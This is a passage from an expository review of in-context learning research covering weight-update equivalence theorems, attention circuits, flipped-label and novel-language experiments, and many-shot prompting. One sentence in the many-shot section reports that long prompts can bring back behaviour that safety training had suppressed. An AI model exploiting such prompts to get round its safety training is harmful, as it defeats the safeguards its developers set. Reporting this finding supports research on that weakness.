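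$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

The equation on the right holds whenever *a* is nonzero, because $a^{\top}a$ equals $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator. Everything after this multiplication then continues exactly as it would with the context. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single outer product.

Suppose *W* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are. For some token, attention gives (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The difference is (0, 2), and the length of *a* is 1, so

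$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix turns (1, 0) into the vector that the context would have produced. Other patches would give the same result, such as one with the rows (0, 0) and (2, 5), because the 5 multiplies a zero. The formula gives the patch with the smallest sum of squared entries, and that patch doesn't change *W*'s output for inputs at right angles to *a*.

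That also means the patch may not work for another token. Suppose attention gives a second token (0, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. The first patch leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second token needs its own patch, with the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The theorem gives a different weight change for each token, while fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every later question. A single patch for all tokens, like the one Mazzawi and colleagues computed, is generally only an approximation.

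### Extensions to modern models

The blocks in real language models also add the input of each part to its output, rescale vectors between steps and may use several matrices where the simple block has one. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to any token position, any block in the stack and a more realistic arrangement of rescaling. They checked it on a five-layer transformer trained on regression and left tests on language models to later work.

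*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers most current designs, including Llama, Gemma, Falcon and Qwen. Many of these models lack the additive terms that the original proof used to absorb part of the context's effect. In Gemma, the researchers instead patched two matrices in each feed-forward part and the vector that scales its output. The paper also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward parts for each token.

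They tried the method on a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They prompted the original model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the viewpoint of a slightly annoyed robot. They gave the patched model neither the prompt nor the words it had already written, but computed new patches for every token. With 32-bit numbers, both models chose the same token every time. With 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

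To compute each set of patches, Goldwaser and colleagues first ran the original model with the full context and recorded every layer's output. They then calculated which weights would produce the same outputs without the context. The patched model didn't need the context only because the original model had already processed it. The experiment confirms that the formulas are correct for real language models, but it can't show that those models compute the patches themselves.

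### What the theorem explains

Dherin and colleagues state that the model computes no such patch, and they describe the equivalent computation as "never performed on the hardware". Goldwaser and colleagues also warn that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 5, so that an input of 2 gives 10 and an input of 6 gives 30. Tripling the weight to 15 makes the input of 2 give 30 as well. As long as the smaller input isn't zero, such a weight exists regardless of what made the input larger or whether 30 is a good answer. For the same reason, the theorem holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt that contains no examples. The existence of such a weight change therefore doesn't show that training taught the model to learn from its context.

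Dherin and colleagues also showed that, as the context grows token by token, the sequence of patches has the form of gradient descent, because one can define a loss for which each small change to the patch is a gradient step. But they point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. Suppose a weight goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4 for no reason. We can still choose a loss to fit each change after it has happened. With a step size of 1, the loss −2*w* has a gradient of −2, which gives the rise of 2, and the loss *w* has a gradient of 1, which gives the fall of 1.

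A commenter on *Paper*, a forum post about von Oswald and colleagues' results, similarly said that any program can be described as optimising something, if we pick a function that is highest when the program does what it does anyway. The commenter thought that an optimiser in a meaningful sense should be able to adapt to a different objective.

The description is informative only if the changes follow the gradient of a loss that someone could have specified in advance, such as the error on the task. Dherin and colleagues showed that this can happen with linear attention and suitably chosen weights. The patches then add up to one gradient step on the squared error of a regression problem, much as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

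They also tested a transformer with softmax attention that had been trained on regression. They gave it increasingly many examples and computed the patch for each number of examples. Separately, they fine-tuned the model's feed-forward weights on the same examples. The error on new questions fell similarly with both methods, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

The similar fall in error is unsurprising, since any two methods that learn the task will become more accurate as examples accumulate. The similar directions are better evidence, because many different weight changes would give the same answers. But this transformer had trained on exactly this kind of problem, so the result doesn't establish that a language model's patches follow a task loss. Repeating Deutch and colleagues' comparison with random weights here would help show how much of the similarity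 depends on training.

In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, to which the theorem also applies. With attention, each additional example changed the patch less than the one before, until it hardly changed at all. With the recurrent layer, the patches kept changing erratically. Recurrent networks of this kind are known to be worse at in-context learning, so how the patches change may indicate something about how well a network learns, although their existence does not.

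### Circuits in language models

To find out whether a model takes gradient steps, researchers have to trace how information gets from the examples to the answer. They usually do this by replacing some activations with those from a slightly different prompt. If the answer changes to match the one the other prompt would produce, those activations carried the relevant information.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this in three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts contained up to 12 sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after every pleasant sentence and "bar" after every complaint. The model then had to label a new sentence. No training text could have assigned "foo" to pleasant sentences, so the model had to get that rule from the prompt.

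The circuit works like a lookup table. In the middle layers, about 20 attention heads copy the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", to the position of the label that follows it. Each label position then holds both the label and the class of its sentence. When the model reaches the new sentence, it computes that sentence's class. About 90 heads in the upper layers then find the label positions with a matching class and copy their labels to the output.

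Gao and Gao tested the two pieces of information separately. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the model's preference reversed. In Qwen3-4B, copying only the values at the label positions in nine upper layers from the swapped prompt to the original produced 86% of that effect. When they instead put a sentence of the opposite class before one of the labels, most of the effect came from the keys at the label positions. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length made almost no difference.

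Other heads regulate the lookup. Some in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the upper heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and favour neither label. About two dozen heads reduce the probability of the most recent label. Without them, the model becomes biased towards that label.

This circuit is good evidence that the models use the examples as stored pairs. Whether it counts as gradient descent depends on how many steps the term requires. A single gradient step from an empty memory just stores each label under its class, as in linear attention, and a lookup in that memory is much like what the upper heads do, apart from the softmax. A second step would have to compare the stored labels with a first prediction and correct the remaining error, as the deeper regression networks did. The circuit Gao and Gao describe has no stage that does this.

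They studied only short prompts with two classes in detail, and excluded instructions and longer tasks, so models may use other methods for other prompts. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how information flows through Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, and describes the model as first interpreting the examples in context and then combining them. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that in-context learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads. These heads carry a compact description of the task to the question, much like the task vectors in Gibson and colleagues' small networks. The model could compute this description by optimisation or by simple averaging.

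### Looking for an error signal

Gradient descent makes larger corrections after larger errors, and researchers can look for this pattern in language models. English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and each verb tends to appear more often in one structure than the other. After hearing one structure, people are more likely to use it themselves, especially if it was unusual for the verb. Language models behave similarly, which led Zhou and other researchers to argue in 2025 that in-context learning involves error-driven updates.

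Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal inside three Llama models. They had a model process sentences with a particular verb and structure, and recorded its activations at the verb. They then averaged these activations into a steering vector and added it while the model processed a new sentence on its own. From about the middle layers on, this made the model favour the structure from the earlier sentences.

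The vectors contained information about which structure each verb normally prefers. When the researchers edited a vector to reverse that preference, the effect on the new sentence changed as they expected. The vectors also contained information about how surprising the earlier sentences had been. But adding unedited vectors did not produce larger effects after more surprising sentences, so the model apparently did not use this information when processing the new sentence.

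This doesn't rule out error-driven updating, because a steering vector captures only part of what a model takes from its context. A larger response to surprising examples wouldn't establish gradient descent either, because Bayesian updating also predicts it. In the urn example, a red ball raises the probability of urn B more if the model had assigned B a low probability than if it had assigned B a probability close to 1. Stronger evidence would be finding a quantity in the activations that equals the difference between a prediction and a label, and showing that editing it changes the later layers' correction by the right amount.

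### What training selects

Even a complete description of the circuit would not explain why training produced it. For regression, proofs by Ahn and colleagues and by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett connect gradient steps directly to a lower training loss, but there is no comparable result for gradient descent in models trained on text. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-J's in-context learning on a news dataset stayed about the same over a long stretch of training while its weights kept changing. Any explanation therefore has to work for many settings of the weights, not just the few that a particular construction requires.

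The evidence about training is somewhat better for lookup than for gradient descent. Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch on a labelling task, and it developed the same main parts as the language models. The small network developed the mechanism that suppresses lookup when no label has repeated only if the training loss penalised looking up a label in that case. Showing that training similarly determines whether a language model performs gradient descent would require changing the text it trains on and checking whether the error-correcting computation appears or disappears.

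## Do examples teach new tasks or only identify known ones?

Worked examples in a prompt can help a language model in two ways. In task recognition, the examples identify a familiar task, and the model answers using what it learned in training. In task learning, the model picks up a new relation between inputs and answers from the examples. Most prompts allow both, so researchers have to construct unusual prompts to tell the two apart.

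### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt's examples. A prompt might contain 16 favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and 16 hostile ones labelled "positive". The researchers still scored answers by the ordinary meaning of the words, so a model that followed the reversed labels would get nearly everything wrong, while one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy.

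When every label in the examples was reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Because there were only two possible answers, this means it gave the reversed one 77.5% of the time. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. Flan-PaLM models, which Google had trained further to follow instructions, also did not fall below chance.

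The large models used the pairing of reviews and labels, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that examples only show the topic and format. A defender of the selection view could reply that "say the opposite" is a familiar task, which the models recognised and combined with their knowledge of film reviews.

It is also unclear which answer a model should give. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) includes a similar test that grades a model "Intelligence" if it follows the flipped labels and "Parrot" if it reports the ordinary sentiment. But the prompt does not show whether the user has adopted an odd convention or made mistakes, so a model that reports the ordinary sentiment may still have understood the examples.

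### Labels with no meaning

Arbitrary labels avoid this ambiguity. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. Instruction training improved accuracy with these labels, although it had made the Flan-PaLM models worse at following flipped ones. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the same model without instruction training.

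Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used arbitrary labels to measure recognizing a known task and learning a new one separately. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. Prompts with correct labels allow both recognition and learning, while prompts with random labels allow only recognition. The third kind did not describe the task and used numbers as labels, with a new assignment of numbers to classes each time, so a model could do well only by learning the assignment.

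With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and longer prompts improved accuracy almost no further. When numbers replaced the ordinary labels, large models improved steadily as they were given more examples, but small models did poorly with any number of examples. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with ordinary labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

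This helps explain why random labels reduced performance so little in the experiment by Min and colleagues. Most of their models were fairly small, and they used 16 examples, so recognizing a known task accounted for much of the performance they measured.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during training and found that they compete, and that models were worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

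However, the arbitrary-label test requires very little learning. A model that can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones only has to learn whether 0 means good or bad. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model might be mapping the examples back to concepts from its training, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. A more demanding test would use classes that the model cannot already distinguish.

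### A task that training could not have contained

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, built such a test from private messages between two of them. The prompt contained messages labelled by writer, and the model had to predict who wrote a new one. The messages had never been public, so the model could not have learned from its training text how these two people write. LLaMA-2 models of every size did better than guessing and improved with more examples. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-trained model, was the only model tested that did not.

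The models' weights surely encoded that people write in different styles and which features of a text distinguish them. But the link between a style and a particular author could have come only from the prompt. A human expert who identifies the author of an anonymous letter also relies on general knowledge of style, and we would still say that the expert learned each suspect's style from the writing samples.

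Kossen and colleagues then asked whether models learn as an ideal algorithm would. They expected such an algorithm to use the labels, find the true relation given enough data, and treat all the data equally.

The models did use the labels. This didn't always show up in accuracy, which depends only on which answer is most probable. A right answer counts as correct whether the model gives it a probability of 0.9 or 0.6. Kossen and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities. With random labels, the largest LLaMA-2 model did worse on all nine of their datasets. On film reviews, the typical probability it gave to the right answer was about 40% lower than with correct labels.

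With flipped labels, the models reached better-than-chance accuracy on the new rule, but they stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped closing well before the prompt was full. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot remove the effect of what a model learns in training. They disputed Wei and colleagues' conclusion about both small and large models, because the small models they tested did respond to flipped labels and the large ones did not completely override what they had learned before.

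The models also did not treat all examples equally. In one test, the examples switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through, and in another they switched the other way. Both prompts contained equal numbers of each, but the models favoured whichever rule came last. This is a flaw if the examples are a random sample from one source, but it is often the right policy in a conversation, where a later message may correct an earlier one.

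Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that real learning algorithms may also fall short of their ideal. Their results show a learner that has strong priors and gives more weight to recent evidence, which would also describe many human learners.

### De Wynter's test with formal tasks

The largest of these studies is de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. De Wynter first argues that in-context learning meets the definition of learning in the probably-approximately-correct (PAC) framework. This framework limits a learner's errors but allows the learner to be a frozen model together with its prompt.

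Wies, Levine and Shashua had already applied the framework to prompts in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They proved that a frozen model can learn a task efficiently from examples if its training data were a mixture of hidden tasks. They added that in this setting the model is identifying a task more than learning it. De Wynter's argument doesn't settle whether models identify tasks or learn them, and a given model has to be tested to see whether it meets the definition.

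De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks from computer science, with up to 100 examples per prompt. A program generated the items, such as strings of symbols and mazes, so that the models could not have memorised them. The labels on 5% of the items were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task would score about 95%.

The table gives the models' average accuracy with the best combination of prompt and number of examples, and the highest accuracy of any single model. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network) where de Wynter tested them.

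| Task | Best average | Best model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a network exactly once? | 89% | 93% | Not tested |
| Do these purchases from a vending machine leave the stated balance? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 83% | Not tested |
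| Do these additions and removals turn one stack of symbols into another? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Do these moves lead from the start of a maze to its exit? | 63% | 70% | Not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| What balance do these purchases leave? | 16% | 20% | Not tested |

Accuracy rose with the number of examples for every kind of prompt, and the highest average accuracy mostly came with 50 or 100 examples. Differences between models and between prompts shrank with more examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but came close to the normal level once there were enough examples. The examples evidently gave the models information that the instructions did not.

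Some of the improvement came only from putting answers in the right format. De Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, so average accuracy on the even-zeros task was 16% with two examples and no instructions, below the 50% or so that guessing would give. The best scores mostly came from prompts that also described the task, so the table doesn't show what the models learned from examples alone.

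In another variation, GPT-4o received only examples with the answer "no". On average it did at least as well as with the usual mixture, though its results varied more. Such examples contain little information about where the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies, so the model must have relied heavily on the descriptions or on what it already knew.

De Wynter also made the test items increasingly different from the examples, for instance by changing the size of a maze. Accuracy fell slightly for most prompts. It fell almost three times as steeply for prompts that made the model reason step by step, even though these gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. Performance also varied across related tasks. A very simple kind of machine can solve both the "abcabb" task and the maze-exit task, but the models' best averages on them differed by 31 points.

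De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one". In this view, models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt rather than the relations that define the task, so they do well only when the examples are representative of the new cases.

This conclusion depends on a strict standard. The usual version of the framework tests a learner on new items from the same distribution as its examples, but de Wynter also requires success on other distributions. The conventional methods mostly failed this requirement too, because their accuracy fell on unfamiliar items in every task except the one about even zeros. They also had an advantage in the main comparison, since they could train on 2,000 examples.

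### Tests on models from 2026

De Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024 but left out models trained to reason at length before answering. De Wynter expected those models to do better but remain fragile.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. They invented a tiny computer that moves along a row of zeros and ones, flips bits and repeats steps. A hidden program for this computer, at most six instructions long, turned one binary string into another. The model saw up to eight input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. Because the programs are so short, they could list all of them and calculate what an ideal Bayesian predictor would answer after each example.

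The best models got 92% right after eight examples, and GPT-5.6 got 86%. The average over all the models, some of them very small, was 62%. The ideal predictor was always right after five examples. On the tasks it solved, a typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the ideal predictor.

The models' mistakes suggest that they often resorted to copying. After eight examples, 70% of the wrong answers from models accessed through online services were exact copies of an output in the prompt. The models were most likely to copy the latest example, much as Kossen and colleagues' models favoured the latest rule.

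Across all the tests, adding an example turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times, but it also turned a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times. The ideal predictor had one such setback for every nine gains and always recovered. Further training after the main phase seemed to make setbacks more common. In one family of models, they rose from 9 in the basic version to 39 in the version trained to follow instructions and 54 in the one trained to reason.

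The ideal predictor has the tiny computer's rules built in, but the models were told only that a fixed program had produced the outputs. That left many more possibilities to rule out, so the models could reasonably need more examples. It does not justify the setbacks, because every example agreed with the hidden program and so gave a model that had already identified the program no reason to abandon it.

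No website is likely to list these programs with their outputs. However, a short program may do something ordinary, such as copying a string or flipping its first bit, and the ideal predictor could answer about a quarter of the tasks without any examples. So even on these tasks, a model can often succeed by combining operations it already knows. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends studying how well a model learns a new task depending on how that task relates to those in training, which treats novelty as a matter of degree.

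### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so a language model could hardly have learned its vocabulary in training. But a linguist has published a 500-page grammar of it, and in 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used that grammar to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and then has to translate between Kalamang and English.

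*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) investigated which parts of the book helped. The researchers separated its translated example sentences and word pairs from its grammar explanations, then gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the characters and words match a human translation.

| Material in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
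|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book but produced most or all of the improvement. Translation into Kalamang did score 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the scores closely followed the share of test words that appeared in each kind of material. They found no evidence that the model used the explanations to translate.

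Later work mostly agrees. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports that adding grammatical information did not improve translation, and that asking models to reason step by step made the results worse. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes a study of 16 languages in which models given both a dictionary and a grammar book produced "almost usable" translations into English from the least documented languages. It also reports that later research cast doubt on whether models understand the grammar.

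Models can make some use of grammar in other tasks. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a scrambled one. It did best when given the translated examples plus a list of grammatical features, such as word order. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes a way to train models to use reference materials better, so the weakness may partly reflect how developers have trained them.

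The Kalamang results count against the view that a prompt only selects existing skills. The model could already translate, but it had never learned the Kalamang words, so the prompt could not have just selected them. It learned them from the context, at least for the length of the session. However, the experiments give no sign that it learned the rules of the language from the author's descriptions.

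Learning through weights was not consistently better than learning in context. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 26.6 with the same sentences in its context. When translating into English, the small model scored 28.6 and Gemini scored 33.1.

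### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison more carefully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or by fine-tuning, then tested whether it could draw conclusions from them.

One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the model one of their descriptions and four names to choose from. The model was almost always right with all the facts in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it tended to choose names that had come after a description in training.

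The model also did much better in context when it had to combine two statements. For example, it had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

The difference was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning on this set led to some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Both methods did poorly when the model had read only which larger category a category belonged to and had to infer everything else about it.

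Lampinen and colleagues repaired much of fine-tuning's weakness. They had a model read the facts in context and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than in-context learning. So the flexibility came from in-context learning, and fine-tuning stored the results.

In-context learning sometimes generalises no better than fine-tuning. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two classes, and the model had to learn where the line lay. Its accuracy rose about equally fast with both methods.

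In-context learning and fine-tuning produced different patterns of errors. In context, the model tended to assume that the label depended on which of the two numbers was larger. It also gave too much weight to numbers it had already seen. After fine-tuning, the model was biased towards certain lines too, but its tendency to compare the numbers was weaker.

The order of the examples could also mislead the model. When the labels "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the next label in the sequence was always "Baz", and the model gave that answer for every new pair of numbers. It had picked up the alternation, a real regularity in the prompt, instead of the one the researchers intended.

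### Fragile learning and no learning

If learning required success on unfamiliar kinds of cases, fine-tuning would often not count as learning. The same standard is therefore a hard one to apply to in-context learning, though people sometimes do so when they cite De Wynter's results to deny that it is learning. The fine-tuned Gemini could not reverse a simple statement it had trained on, but that doesn't mean it learned nothing from training. Prior beliefs also affect both kinds of learning. Kossen and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the usual labels with others made fine-tuning less effective too.

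Fragility is better evidence of what a model has learned than of whether it learned. The model that answered "Baz" every time had learned the order of the labels. A model that translates Kalamang words but ignores the grammar has learned vocabulary. In Tom Mitchell's terms, each had improved at some class of tasks, though a narrower class than its user wanted.

Models can also fail to learn a task from examples at all. When de Wynter asked models to calculate the balance left after a series of purchases, the best average accuracy was 16%, and additional examples made almost no difference. The same models did improve with examples when asked whether a stated balance was correct, although their accuracy fell when the test items became less familiar.

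## What hundreds or thousands of examples add

GPT-3 had room for 10 to 100 worked examples in its context, but many later models can fit hundreds or thousands. Longer prompts offer a new way to compare the accounts of in-context learning. If examples only identify a task, adding more should stop helping once the task is clear, whereas a model that learns from them should keep improving until it has mastered the task.

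### The curve each account predicts

The two predictors from the earlier urn example illustrate the difference. The table shows the probability each gives to drawing another red ball when the urn contains only red balls.

| Red balls so far | Choosing between two known urns | Estimating any mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

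The predictor that chooses between known urns stops improving after about ten balls. The other predictor's remaining error after *n* balls is 1/(*n* + 2), so when *n* is large, doubling it roughly halves the error. Researchers call this kind of relation a power law.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the curve that identification should produce. After *n* examples, the expected probability of the right answer is

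$$p(n) = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)\,P^-, \qquad w_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors of the right task and of the alternatives, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities those tasks assign to a correct example. *K* measures how much the model gets out of each example, and $w_n$ is the probability of the right task given the examples so far. As *n* grows, $w_n$ approaches 1 and the curve flattens at P⁺, which is 0.8 in the urn example.

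Real curves are harder to interpret. Identification can be slow if the known tasks are very similar. For example, it would typically take about 11,000 draws to reach nine-to-one odds that an urn has 51% red balls rather than 50%. A learner's curve also flattens once the learner has mastered the task. Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on data from five artificial sources, so a model only had to identify the source. Even then, a power law fitted the full curves about as well as their formula did, though their formula was somewhat better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. They also found that long prompts can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

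An error curve that rises at first is more informative. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), Lin and Lee proved that error can rise with the first few examples and fall later. This can happen when the inputs resemble those of a familiar task but the right answers differ. Error rises because the model identifies the wrong task, then falls as it learns the right one. If the labels on film reviews are flipped, for instance, a few examples might lead a model to apply the ordinary labels, and it would need many more to adopt the reversed ones.

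A model might instead find the examples most like the new question and copy their answers. More examples would then keep helping, because they make a close match more likely. Accuracy can therefore rise with the number of examples just as it would if the model were learning. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary which examples the prompt contains, as well as how many.

### The first studies of long prompts

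Two studies from 2024 showed that long prompts often work, though the models they used are now old. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds to thousands of examples. The model generally did better than with a few examples, both in classification and in tasks with longer answers. They also reported that long prompts could override pretraining biases that short prompts did not. This is hard to explain if examples only identify a task, although Kossen and colleagues had found that such biases never disappeared completely in the models they tested.

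*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested models with about 7 billion parameters. Most tasks involved sorting short questions or requests into between 6 and 151 categories. With a version of Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. Ten examples can't illustrate 151 categories, so some of this gain must have come from covering more categories.

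Fine-tuning usually needed more data than prompting to do as well. On most datasets, the best results came from fine-tuning all the weights on far more examples than would fit in the context. But on the dataset with 151 categories, fine-tuning never did better than a prompt with the same number of examples.

Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the gain came from finding similar examples. For each question, a search program picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it. On banking queries in 77 categories, this raised accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points when the prompt had one example, but by only 4.9 points when it had 1,500. The smaller gain is expected if the model finds near matches itself, since 1,500 random examples probably include several.

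Bertsch and colleagues also had the model process each example using only the earlier examples near it and a block at the start of the prompt, while letting it use every example to answer the final question. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its usual performance on the banking queries. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve more relevant examples, not because it builds up a better rule as it processes the prompt.

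The experiment is good evidence that the model doesn't form a rule gradually over the whole prompt. But it could still combine the examples when it reaches the question. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a single gradient step needs only attention from the question to the examples, so the experiment can't rule out such a step. Retrieval can also be a form of learning, as it is in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

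### Near matches or a general rule

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) directly tested how much models depend on examples similar to the question. They removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the question or the 10% least similar, then divided the score without the least similar examples by the score without the most similar ones. A model that scored 80% without the least similar examples and 60% without the most similar ones would have a ratio of 1.33. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples matter about as much as dissimilar ones.

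Classification tasks had high ratios, even when the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Summarisation and most mathematics tasks had ratios near 1, which Zou and colleagues took to mean that these tasks require a model to learn from all the examples. However, the ratio would also be near 1 if the model made little use of any of them, and adding examples did not consistently improve results on several of the reasoning tasks.

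Tests with numbers give stronger evidence that models can do more than copy. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) had language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters predict the outputs of unfamiliar functions with up to four inputs. Their errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a standard method of fitting smooth curves, and well below those from copying the nearest example's output. A model has to combine several examples to get errors this low.

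Whether a model can use hundreds of examples this way depends on its training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compared a Qwen language model before and after further pretraining intended to improve many-shot learning. The table shows accuracy on sylvine, a dataset for classifying rows of measurements.

| Method | 8 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 61% | 61% | 65% | 60% |
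| Language model after further pretraining | 56% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51% | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 60% | 88% | 91% | 91% |

The original model's curve is almost flat, even though the other methods improved with more examples. After further pretraining, the language model improved much as a conventional learning algorithm does and did considerably better than nearest neighbours. But on another dataset, called splice, its accuracy with 512 examples was 53%, compared with 67% for nearest neighbours.

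Similarity also doesn't explain the gains on some reasoning tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples with worked solutions. Models trained to reason before answering improved steadily on mathematics, while ordinary models had erratic results and often got worse. With 128 geometry examples instead of 16, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, and its reasoning before each answer became 24% shorter.

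Chung and colleagues improved banking classification by selecting the examples whose questions most resembled the new one. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, examples selected this way did worse than a random or deliberately dissimilar set. Two geometry problems can have similar wording but need different methods. As the number of examples grew, their order mattered more on these reasoning tasks and less in classification.

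Chung and colleagues call this "in-context test-time learning" and recommend ordering examples so that each leads smoothly to the next. Their results rule out the explanation that the model matches questions to examples by their wording. But it could still be matching them by method of solution, or the examples could be activating methods it learned in training.

### When more examples stop helping

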